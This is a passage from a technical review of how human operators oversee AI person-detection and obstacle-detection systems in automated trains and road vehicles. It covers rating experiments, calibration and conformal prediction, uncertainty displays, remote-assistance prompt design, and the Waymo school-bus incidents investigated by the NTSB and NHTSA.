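In the first two experiments, participants deducted almost 30 points for missing someone who was hard to see, but only about 12 more for missing someone in plain view. They deducted 16 points for a false alarm, such as a marked poster or safety vest. Participants may have rated misses lower partly because many of the missed people were in the train's path, while nearly all the false alarms were outside it. Outside the path, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only within 40 metres of the train.

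The written explanations roughly indicate how many mistakes participants noticed. In the first experiment, two-thirds of the sequences contained a miss, and participants mentioned misses in 62.7% of their explanations. In the second, a third of the sequences contained a miss and another third a false alarm, and participants mentioned misses in 30.4% of their explanations and false alarms in 28.3%. So participants evidently noticed most mistakes when they could compare marked and unmarked pictures, take their time, and focus on judging the marks. In the third experiment, they mentioned misses in only 52.6% of their explanations, although two-thirds of the sequences again contained one. Some participants may have noticed two mistakes and written about only one.

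Participants also gave the AI credit for marks they could not check. In the first experiment, they praised it for marking a person who was still only a tiny dot in the distance. Those marks were correct, and the experiment contained no false alarms. But an operator who takes such a mark as proof that the AI sees better than they do would be just as impressed if it had mistaken a signpost for a person.

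A false alarm lowered the score by only 6 points when the AI had also missed someone, compared with 16 when it was the only mistake. Müller contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which people searched for faults with an AI's help. A miss combined with a false highlight elsewhere reduced their performance by more than the two mistakes did separately. The faults were hard to spot, and participants often overlooked the ones the AI had missed. A false mark can therefore do considerable harm while people are still searching, even if they consider it minor once they have seen both mistakes.

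Participants also judged brief misses harshly. In the first experiment, their average rating was almost the same when the AI missed someone in three of the ten images (55.5) as in all ten (57.8). Software that combines several images can still brake after a brief miss, so an operator who sees a detection box flicker may lose more confidence in the system than they should.

### Why position mattered most

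The position of the missed person affected ratings more than any other factor. For hard-to-see people in the first experiment, the average rating was 36.3 when the missed person was in the train's path and less than 40 metres away, and 81.9 when they were outside the path and more than 80 metres away. The other two experiments produced similar gaps of 42 and 40 points.

An instruction video had told participants that the AI only detected people and could not assess danger. Müller suggests that they still judged whether the AI would prevent a collision rather than whether it had found everyone. Distant people also look smaller, which makes a miss easier to forgive, but this cannot explain the whole effect. Within 40 metres, the average rating was 68.6 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person beside the train's path, about 32 points higher than when it missed one in the path. The scenes differed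 in other ways too, because Müller took them from existing recordings and could not balance every factor.

Giving more weight to people in the train's path makes sense for an operator deciding on a release, but it may hide a fault from someone auditing the detector. If a detector overlooks a person crouching on a platform, it may also overlook a person crouching on the track, because its task doesn't involve the rails. An auditor who disregards the first mistake loses a warning about the second. A control centre that relies on its operators to report detection faults could miss the same warnings, since operators might report only the faults that looked dangerous at the time.

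Some participants also said a pram on the tracks should count as a person because it might hold a child. This caution is sensible, and train drivers reason similarly, but it means people may not report some false alarms as mistakes.

### Similar images as an explanation of danger

Detecting people is a narrower task than judging whether they are in danger. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 lay participants to evaluate a simulated AI that classified 60 images of people near tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. For each image, participants accepted or rejected the classification, then saw five snippets from other images, presented as what the AI had "seen", and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The table's example is a person walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over six kinds of scene.

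| What the five snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks (precise) | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks (generalisation) | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks (wrong action) | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places, on and off the tracks (wrong relation to the tracks) | 39.9 |
| People wearing blue jeans (irrelevant) | 31.9 |

Müller had expected participants to rate generalisation as highly as precision. Snippets of people walking, sitting and kneeling on the tracks suggest that the model has learned that being on the tracks is dangerous, whatever the person is doing. Snippets that all show the wrong action suggest a consistent mistake. But participants rated these two kinds of snippets about equally. Of their short descriptions of the snippets, 77% mentioned the relation to the tracks and only 39% mentioned an action, so many participants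 may have overlooked what the people were doing. They also often criticised variety, so they may have assumed that the best snippets were the most similar ones.

Participants noticed when the AI was right for the wrong reason. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, the average rating was 90.8 with precise snippets and 44.3 with irrelevant ones.

The experiment provides less support for using such snippets to stop a wrong release. When participants rejected the classification "not dangerous", they rated the AI low whatever the snippets showed, and only irrelevant snippets had a clear additional effect. More importantly, participants had to accept or reject the classification before they saw any snippets, so the experiment shows how explanations affect people's opinion of an AI, but not whether explanations help people notice its wrong decisions.

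### When the similar images are too similar

A set of similar images may also reveal that a model depends on something irrelevant, for example if the images keep showing the same background. If all the dangerous scenes in the training data come from one place, the model may learn to recognise the place instead of the danger (shortcut learning). It may also learn the danger but tie it too closely to details of the training images (overfitting). In both cases, the model may fail on another railway line.

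In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people notice this sign. Their 59 participants, again not experts, evaluated a simulated AI that classified images of railway trespassers as dangerous or not. Each of the 128 trials included five similar images. The person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background either matched the classified image in all five or differed from it in two or three. All the photographs came from a railway testing facility, and their backgrounds differed only in superficial ways unrelated to danger.

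| Feature | Average rating when it matched in all five images | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher when it kept the relevant features constant, especially distance, but they did not rate it lower for repeating the background. For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed the average rating by less than 5 points. Of the rest, 14 preferred it to repeat and five preferred it to vary. When the distance varied, participants on average preferred a constant background, so they were rewarding the AI for keeping an irrelevant feature constant when it had apparently failed to use the most relevant one.

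An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will recognise other images. They may have ignored the background because they were judging which features mattered for danger, not which the AI had used. The repetition might have been easier to notice if the "varied" sets had contained five different backgrounds instead of repeating the original one in two or three images. In practice, however, the problem would probably be harder to see. Müller and Klausing give the example of images that never repeat a scene but all come from rural areas or all show sunny weather.

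Earlier experiments had found that concept-based explanations can help people detect a model's biases. According to Müller and Klausing, those experiments typically used simple features that fit into a small patch of an image, such as a watermark on a medical scan. People notice a watermark when a snippet contains nothing else, but they can easily ignore the background behind a person on the tracks because the part they care about looks right. The blue jeans in the previous experiment were easier to reject because those snippets left out the tracks.

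### From lay participants to trained operators

Train drivers would probably respond differently to some of these explanations. In the interviews, the drivers paid close attention to people's actions and possible intentions, which the lay participants rarely mentioned. A driver might therefore object to snippets that show people standing when the person in the picture is walking towards the tracks.

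Rail experience would not necessarily help people recognise repeated backgrounds as a problem, and could even make it harder. Drivers legitimately use the surroundings to judge danger, so they might take a repeated station or crossing as evidence that the AI understands the setting. People trained in AI are more likely to know why such repetition is suspicious. In *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025), the journal version of her rating experiments, Müller similarly expects AI experts to be more sensitive to a system's actual capabilities and railway experts to focus even more on danger. She also notes that training often fails to remove biases.

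As with the driver interviews, using still images is less of a limitation for a stopped vehicle than for a moving one. Participants in Müller's rating experiments had roughly one to three minutes per sequence. But live video would show movement that is hard to see in a series of stills, such as the sheeting lifting in the wind, and might make an unmarked person easier to notice.

The frequency of mistakes is a more serious difference. In the rating experiments, the AI made a mistake in two out of every three sequences, and participants only had to judge its performance. An operator may see hundreds of correct overlays before one that fails to mark a person, and also has to decide what the train should do. Participants also had an unmarked picture beside the marked one, which a control centre could easily provide but might leave out to save screen space. The proportion of mistakes that participants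 noticed is therefore probably close to the best an operator could achieve with similar scenes.

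## How to communicate uncertainty in perception

An overlay usually draws the same box whether the detector's score was 0.51 or 0.99. If the display showed how uncertain the system was, the operator could concentrate on the detections that most need checking. The operator also needs to know what the remaining doubt is about, which a single figure such as "98% clear" doesn't show.

### What can be uncertain

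In the plastic-sheeting example, the system could be uncertain about five things, and each calls for a different check.

| What is uncertain | Example at the sheeting | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A faint lidar echo behind the sheeting may be a second object or only rain | More scans, or another sensor |
| Kind | It may be loose plastic, or plastic covering something solid | A thermal camera, or someone who lifts the edge |
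| Position | The far end may reach the neighbouring track | A view from another angle |
| Future movement | A gust may blow it clear or into the overhead line | Wind readings and a minute of video |
| Coverage | No sensor has a view of the ground beside the third coach | A camera there, or the train crew |

Designers easily forget sensor coverage because a detector produces no score for places outside its view. An empty area on the display can mean either that the sensors found nothing there or that they never covered it.

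The cause of the uncertainty matters too. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. Noise comes from factors such as distance, poor image quality or an object partly hidden behind another, and more training does not remove it. More data can reduce the gaps in learning.

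If rain is blurring the sheeting, the operator can wait for a lull and request a new picture. But if the model was not trained on images of wet sheeting at night, a sharper picture may produce the same wrong answer with a higher confidence score, so the operator should judge the scene themselves or send someone to look.

Noise is easier to estimate than ignorance. Ries and colleagues use a detector that learns to predict the coordinates of each box and the likely size of its error. Developers typically estimate ignorance by comparing the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model, which takes more computing time. Models with the same gap in their training may also produce the same wrong output. The safe.trAIn project found no sufficient method for recognising scenes from outside the training data, so a display that reports only noise may show high confidence when a scene is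 new to the system.

### Why a score is not a probability

A detector's score looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. In many detectors, the network calculates a number *z* for a class such as "person", and a formula squeezes it into that range:

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If *z* is 3.5, the score is 0.97. The formula produces a number between 0 and 1 whatever the network has learned, so a score of 0.97 does not guarantee that 97 out of 100 such detections are people. Developers can only check this by comparing scores with the correct answers on labelled images.

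Suppose a developer checks 1,000 detections that each have a score of 0.90. If the scores are calibrated, about 900 of the detections will be correct.

| Time of day | Detections scored 0.90 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Night | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Calibration is perfect on average only because slight underconfidence by day cancels out severe overconfidence at night. A night-shift operator who trusts the 90% expects one wrong detection in ten but gets almost one in two. Rain, fog or an unusual type of line could have the same effect if few of the calibration images include it.

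Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, report an error in the other direction. They used 21,831 driving images to fit a model that converts a road detector's outputs into probabilities. On other images from the same collection, these probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.11 percentage points. But in a separate collection of images taken in fog, about 17% of the detections that the model gave around a 9% chance of being real were real objects. An operator who dismissed them as probable false alarms would have been wrong nearly twice as often as the model's figure implied. The collections differ in more than weather, so fog may not be the only cause.

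Developers should therefore report calibration separately for night, rain and other conditions that affect the sensors. They also need enough examples of each condition. With only 100 night detections, the 54% in the table has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

A perfectly calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. In the earlier invented example, 20 of every 1,000 requests involved a real obstacle, so a system that answered "98% clear" every time would be perfectly calibrated without examining any images. It would lack sensitivity, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) defines as the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones through confidence ratings. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which someone gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings separate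 right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% literally would be badly misled. The paper's experiments concern language models, but the distinction between calibration and sensitivity applies to any confidence figure.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction measures a detector's errors on examples with known answers, then adds a safety margin to its predictions that would have covered most of those errors. The detector itself stays unchanged. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied the method to light signals beside French railway lines. They took 1,395 images from videos filmed from the front of trains on 25 lines and marked every visible signal by hand. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 to calculate the margins, and the other 395 to test the result.

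The aim was a box that contains the whole signal at least 90% of the time, so the accepted failure rate *α* was 0.1. The method has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the held-out images and pair each signal it found with the predicted box.
2. For each pair, measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on the left, right, top and bottom. One version of the method measures this in pixels and another as a fraction of the predicted width or height.
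3. For each side, sort the errors from smallest to largest and select the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*/4), rounded up, where *n* is the number of pairs. With 999 pairs, this is the 975th.
4. On every new image, move each side of the predicted box outwards by the error selected for that side.

The method works because the error for a new signal from the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among the old errors. With 999 old errors, the chance that the new error is no larger than the 975th smallest is at least 97.5%. Each side therefore fails at most 2.5% of the time, and the chance that any of the four sides fails is at most 10%.

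When expressed as fractions of the predicted box's size, the margins were 22% of the width on the left, 21% of the width on the right, 37% of the height at the top and 21% of the height at the bottom. A predicted box 40 pixels wide and 100 high would grow to about 57 by 158, or 2.26 times its original area. Only 10.6% of the predicted boxes covered the whole signal before this correction, compared with 89.4% afterwards, or 92.1% with margins in pixels. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the procedure, so a result slightly below 90% is consistent with it.

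### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all detected signals, so the chance that a particular signal is inside its box may be higher or lower. For example, coverage could be 95% by day and 60% at night. The average also excludes signals that the detector missed. If a detector finds 80 out of 100 signals and the enlarged boxes cover 90% of those, only 72 of the 100 are fully covered.

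Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tried to include missed signals in a second paper, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, based on 3,414 images from 41 lines. They calculated one margin for whole images, so that a signal without a box counted as an error. For two of the three ready-made detectors, no margin could bring the error down to 10%, because a margin only enlarges existing boxes and these detectors returned no box on too many images.

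A more direct solution is to lower the detector's threshold until it misses few enough objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the threshold first, then the margin around each box, and finally a set of possible labels for each object. Lowering the threshold produces more boxes. With a 2% limit on missing boxes, one detector returned 19 to 26 boxes per image on a standard collection of photographs.

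These failure rates are far too high for a release. The rule in step 3 works only if the position it selects exists, which requires *n* to be at least 4/*α* − 1. For *α* = 0.0001, that is 39,999 detected objects, and the margin would then be the largest error among them. The second signal paper expresses doubt that conformal prediction alone can reach sufficiently low risk levels.

### When conditions change

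The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not affect the statistics. Successive video frames violate this because they show nearly the same scene, so the signal researchers kept at least three seconds between frames in their first collection and five in the second. Weather also violates it when most calibration images come from dry days and the new images show rain, which may last for the whole shift.

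Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on road images. They set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With the same threshold at night, the detector missed between 28% and 36%. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which no operator could examine. In the separate collection of bad-weather images, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all conditions, but stayed within the limit with a threshold calibrated for fog.

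Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the current conditions. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera image alone. A railway could use weather stations or the train's rain sensor, although a station ten kilometres away may not detect fog in a cutting.

A system may miss more or less often when conditions change. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method calibrated on slow traffic, where its predicted regions contained the vehicle's actual path 89.7% of the time. In fast traffic, they contained it 99.8% of the time, because fast vehicles mostly drive straight ahead. But *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that the standard method fell short of its target in some mixtures of conditions. Because the direction of the error is hard to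 predict, the display should show whether anyone has tested the system in the present conditions, and stop showing a guarantee if nobody has.

### Forms of display

The same doubt about the sheeting could reach the operator in several forms.

| Form | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Person under sheeting: 2%" | Two per cent sounds negligible |
| Verbal grade | "Low risk" | Operators may disagree about what "low" means |
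| Range of position | A band 20 centimetres wide along each edge | It may look like the edge of a larger object |
| Marked unseen area | Grey shading beside the coaches | Unshaded areas look safe even if the detector has missed something there |
| Competing hypotheses | "Loose sheeting, or sheeting over something solid" | The true explanation may not be on the list |
| Simple alert | An amber border | The operator cannot tell what the doubt is about |

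A display that shows a percentage should state what it refers to. "98%" beside a picture could mean the chance that the object is plastic, that the track is clear, or that the recommendation is right. The percentage should also be no more precise than the evidence supports. To show with 95% confidence that a display of "99.99% clear" is justified, a railway would need about 30,000 independent cases with that rating, all without an obstacle.

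Verbal grades avoid false precision only by hiding the probability, so one operator may take "low risk" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. The railway could at least make the grades consistent by defining each one by what it permits, such as "not clear enough for walking pace".

A range of possible positions is most useful when the display compares it with the space the train needs. Suppose the system estimates that a person is 1.9 metres from the rail, give or take half a metre, and the train needs 1.6 metres. The range shows that the system cannot determine whether the person is clear, whereas 1.9 metres alone would suggest that they are. The range should also be wider for blurred or distant objects. Ries and colleagues enlarged the boxes drawn around detected objects in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and compared fixed margins with margins scaled to the estimated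 noise. Scaling raised the average overlap between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80%, but lowered the share of objects completely inside the box from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%.

The system can show which areas it cannot see without estimating a probability, because it can work them out from the positions of the cameras and of anything blocking their view. When the system recommends going, this may be the most valuable display, because it identifies places to check in a picture that appears empty.

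When the system is unsure what kind of object it has detected, it can show the operator several possible labels. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues calibrate sets of labels so that they contain the correct one at a chosen rate, and they consider a set such as pedestrian, animal and cyclist informative for driving. But in some of their configurations, the sets contained dozens of labels. Ries and colleagues obtained an average of 1.77 labels per object on KITTI with an accepted failure rate of 1%, using a detector that was already over 99% accurate on that dataset. Taylor and colleagues describe a system by Doula and colleagues that replaces a long set with a broader category on an augmented-reality display. For the sheeting, such a category would have to distinguish objects the train can roll over from those it cannot.

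A set that is right 99% of the time can still omit the label that matters. If the system gives "person" a probability of 0.5%, the set may contain only "plastic sheeting", although 0.5% is 50 times the limit for a release at normal speed. Taylor and colleagues use a more suitable rule for deciding which boxes to keep. If avoiding one miss is worth *λ* false alarms, the system keeps every box whose probability of being real is at least

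1/(1 + *λ*).

If *λ* is the ratio of collision loss to delay loss, this limit is the same as the one in the release rule. At a ratio of 10,000, the display would keep showing any dangerous possibility with a probability above about 0.01%. Taylor and colleagues plan to test *λ* only up to 100, and much higher values could fill the screen with false alarms. The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities, and it cannot add an explanation the detector has no label for, such as a person under plastic.

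### A visual alert for remote operators

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested the simplest form of display with 24 participants acting as remote operators. Each participant watched simulated automated vehicles drive around Coventry on a 50-inch screen, in fleets of three, five, seven and nine, for 15 minutes each. They had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to another operator.

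Each vehicle had a forward video, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, a text message giving the reason for a stop, and a coloured border. According to the instructions, green meant the vehicle was not stopped, amber that it had stopped but probably only temporarily, and red that it might be unable to continue. The amber alert appeared after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds.

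In the last event of each session, one vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds, but its border did not change to alert participants. Half of these events were designed to prompt an intervention, and half were harmless delays. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when an intervention was appropriate (p = .004) and when it was unnecessary (p = .002), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more of the stuck vehicles.

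Bogg and Birrell conclude that the alert reduced participants' urge to act by reassuring them that the vehicle was aware of its situation. The same reassurance also discouraged appropriate interventions, so the result is a warning for validation as well as a success. Reassured participants in this experiment left a stationary vehicle alone, but reassured operators would set a vehicle moving if a similar colour accompanied a recommendation to go.

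Participants may also have taken the missing alert for a fault. If the border stayed green, it indicated a moving vehicle while the video and timer showed a stationary one, which would have given participants good reason to call for help. The event without an alert always came last, so practice or tiredness could also have contributed. The alert depended only on how long the vehicle had been stationary, so the experiment did not test how people respond to uncertainty in perception.

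Other information on the screen also strongly affected whether participants intervened. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to intervene (r = .83). Stops for passengers to get in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of unnecessary interventions. Participants said they could not tell how the boarding was going. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle displayed a request for help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. They evidently relied on the messages, so a wrong message could have misled them.

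Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. This is risky as a general rule, because a broken data link also produces no message, so the operator can't tell the two apart. A message such as "cannot determine whether anyone is under the sheeting" avoids this problem and gives the operator something to check.

### Confidence displays in and around cars

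According to the research review in *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), designers have tried percentages, bars, gauges and a simulated heart rate to show drivers how confident an automated car is. The results were mixed. Displays of low confidence reduced drivers' trust and made the system harder to use, and interviewed drivers disagreed sharply about whether they wanted such information. The paper also cites an experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which information about uncertainty encouraged people to think more analytically about a model's predictions and rely on them less, an effect closer to what an operator needs.

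Luo and colleagues' own experiment involved pedestrians, so it is only indirectly relevant to remote operators. In virtual reality, 26 participants crossed a street at night in front of an automated car. In some trials, the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%, and in others it signalled its confidence by braking more or less smoothly. Participants found the percentages easier to notice and understand than the braking, and higher confidence made them feel more positive about the car.

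The car stopped in every trial, whatever percentage it displayed, so the experiment could not show whether the percentages helped anyone make a better decision. The display also left unclear what the percentage referred to. The 20% was meant to represent the car's confidence about the pedestrian's intention and its own decision to give way, but a pedestrian could easily read it as the chance that the car had detected them.

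### What "98% clear" means for a release

A calibrated "98% clear" leaves a 0.02 probability of an obstacle, about 200 times the release rule's limit of 0.0001 for normal speed. A single further check would meet that limit only if it missed no more than about one obstacle in 200. If each check misses one in five, as in the earlier telephone example, and never gives a false alarm, the operator would need four independent checks.

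The operator also needs to know where the 2% comes from. Suppose 1.5% is for a person or solid object under the sheeting, 0.4% for someone beside the coaches, and 0.1% for a second object hidden behind the sheeting. Even if somebody lifts the sheeting and finds nothing, 0.5% remains, which is 50 times the limit. Looking along the coaches would remove most of that remainder, but a better picture of the sheeting would not reduce it.

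Moving at walking pace does not solve the problem either. The higher limit of 0.001 at that speed rests on the assumption that a slow collision does less harm, which is hard to justify for anyone hidden under the sheeting.

The earlier message proposed continuing at 5 km/h and classified the object as plastic sheeting. A version that communicates the uncertainty could read:

> The train should stay stopped. The camera and lidar have detected an object across the left rail, 20 metres ahead. It is either loose sheeting or sheeting over a person or solid object. The middle is 30 centimetres high and has not moved in the wind, and the system earlier classified the object as a person for four seconds. The areas under and behind the sheeting and the ground beside the coaches are not visible. Classification has not been tested at night in rain. Traffic on the neighbouring track needs to be stopped,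 then someone needs to look under and behind the sheeting and along both sides of the train.

This message states that the object exists, because two sensors detected it, and expresses doubt only about what the object is and what the sensors cannot cover. It gives no overall percentage because nobody has measured one for these conditions. The recommendation has also changed from "go" to "stay", because the system cannot rule out a person under the plastic and so has no basis for proposing to drive over it.

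As answers come in, the display can replace each doubt with the result, its source and the time, such as "Nobody beside the coaches, crew report, 22:14".

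## How the question is put and what the operator can answer

After the last message about the plastic sheeting, someone still had to look under it, behind it and along both sides of the train. A system could instead prompt the operator to say whether the object is plastic, or simply whether to proceed. The wording determines which of the five claims (presence, kind, path, harm and action) the operator has to judge, and the available replies determine how much of that judgement the operator can send to the vehicle.

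### Five forms of request

| Form | Example | What the answer settles | What a wrong answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | "Is this plastic sheeting?" | Kind. The software works out the rest | The software applies the wrong rule and may move without asking anything else |
| Approval of one manoeuvre | "Continue at 5 km/h?" | Action, and by implication the other four claims | The vehicle moves, and the log does not show which claim the operator got wrong |
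| Choice among several manoeuvres | "Wait, continue at 5 km/h, or send staff?" | Action, but only among the listed options | The vehicle carries out the wrong option, perhaps because the right one was not on the list |
| Correction of perception | "Mark this object as absent, static or moving" | Presence, and part of kind and path | The vehicle plans its movement from a false picture of the scene |
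| Drawn path or waypoints (points to drive through) | A line round a fallen branch | Path and action, and by implication harm | The vehicle heads for something the operator overlooked, unless its own checks stop it |

The nearest rail equivalent of a drawn path is a speed limit and a stopping point further along the track.

A correct answer to a narrow question can still lead to a wrong release. If the operator correctly confirms that the object is plastic but is not asked about its raised middle, the software may apply its rule about loose plastic and drive over a person lying underneath. Asking the operator to approve a manoeuvre avoids that gap because it covers the whole decision, but the operator can still press "continue" after checking only one of the five claims.

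Correcting the vehicle's perception, unlike drawing a path, may remove the information the vehicle needs to check the operator's instruction. In *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, Nick, Lamesic and Deml make the vehicle responsible for validating that instruction before carrying it out. If an operator draws a line through a parked car, the vehicle can reject the line because it still detects the car. If the operator instead marks the car as absent, the vehicle may have nothing left to check the line against. A correction should therefore apply to one object, in one place, for a short time, and the vehicle should still brake if another sensor detects something close ahead.

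### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes clear weather, a dry road and daylight. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with active signals to stop and remain stopped.

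An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. Once stopped, the Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent (NTSB's term for the operator): "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and no crash occurred.

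The first of the four premises for a human check clearly held, because the system prompted the agent when its own decision might have been wrong. It's much harder to judge whether the agent had evidence that could have revealed a mistake. The NTSB report does not specify what the agent saw, how long the agent looked, or whether the screen offered any reply besides "Yes" and "No".

Those details could change the explanation. Strobing lights are dark between flashes, so a still image might have shown none of them lit. A passing car might have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent might have watched several drivers ignore the bus and inferred that it was not loading. Or the signals might have been clearly visible, and the agent misread the picture or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

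Operator error would not fully explain the event in any case. The software needed help to recognise active signals in clear daylight. It also drove off while the stop arms were extended, and it is unclear from the report whether it still detected them. If the software detects an extended stop arm after the agent has answered "No", that detection is evidence against the answer, and the software could prompt the agent again before moving.

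### Whether better wording could have helped

The Austin prompt combined two questions. "No" is correct if the vehicle ahead is not a school bus or is a school bus with its signals off. But an agent may also press "No" after failing to notice the signals, or because something hides them. The software receives the same answer in all four cases, and only the first two justify driving on.

The wording also meant that answering "No" released the car, and people naturally answer "No" when they haven't seen something. A safer prompt would ask the agent to confirm what must be true before the car moves, for example "Can you see that the red lights are off and both stop arms are folded in?" An agent who couldn't make out the arms would answer "No", and the car would stay stopped. The new wording would not protect against an agent who answers "Yes" out of habit.

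A correct "Yes" to the original question identifies the kind of obstacle and also determines the action, because the car must stay while the signals are active. A correct "No" leaves the action undecided. If the signals are off, a child may still be crossing, so the agent would need to ask about the people around the bus.

Which change would have prevented the error depends on its cause:

- If the picture did not show the signals clearly, a "Cannot tell" reply would have given the agent an honest alternative to "No".
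- If the agent overlooked something visible, separate boxes for lights, stop arms and children would have directed attention to each.
- If the agent pressed the wrong button, a line such as "The car will now drive past the bus" with a button to cancel would have offered a second chance.

All three take time, and a car that waits too long holds up the traffic behind it. But a bus normally finishes loading and leaves, so waiting does far less harm than hitting a child.

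### Keeping software faults apart from wrong answers

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before the January event, and the best documented cause did not involve an agent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's opening document describes a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus and past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off.

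NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the fault. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

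The correction keeps the software from giving priority to clearing the way, but on its own it cannot stop a car that leaves because an agent has told it that the signals are off. The January event could therefore have happened even if the correction worked as Waymo intended.

Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the school district's total as 24 since the start of the school year, with the most recent on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

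In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing its software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, lists the query as RQ26006, opened on 6 November, and adds that the total number of incidents is confidential in the filing.

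Most of the incidents came after the correction, but this is weak evidence that it failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and the cars have since driven for almost a year. Without totals and mileage, nobody outside the regulator and the company can tell whether the rate rose or fell. The later incidents may come from a remnant of the old fault, a new fault, wrong answers from agents, or some mix of these. NHTSA intends to determine the causes, which affect both liability and the remedy. A wrong answer, for example, may call for a different prompt or a better picture.

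### Correcting, drawing and choosing in the laboratory

Two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared ways for an operator to respond when a road vehicle gets stuck. In the first, reported in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml asked 18 people aged 19 to 35 to resolve six situations recorded on a rainy day, including roadworks, junctions and narrow streets. Participants sat at three stacked screens, with the driving video at the top, vehicle data in the middle and a simplified plan of the scene on a touch screen at the bottom.

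Every participant resolved all six situations with each of three methods. In the first, they corrected the vehicle's perception by pressing one of three buttons to classify the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". In the second, they guided the vehicle by drawing its path with a pen, and in the third, by tapping waypoints on the road.

| Average result | Correcting perception | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints |
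|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 low, 21 high) | 4.98 | 6.91 | 6.21 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 4.94 | 5.26 | 4.81 |
| Time per request | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |

Participants found correcting perception significantly less demanding than either alternative (p = .042 against drawing, p = .030 against waypoints). They rated drawing significantly more usable than waypoints (p = .012) and liked waypoints least. The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports no significant differences in workload or usability, which contradicts its results section.

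Pressing a button takes a second or two, so participants probably spent most of the 28 seconds looking at the scene. They got faster during the experiment, partly because they saw each situation three times, so an operator looking at an unfamiliar scene may need longer.

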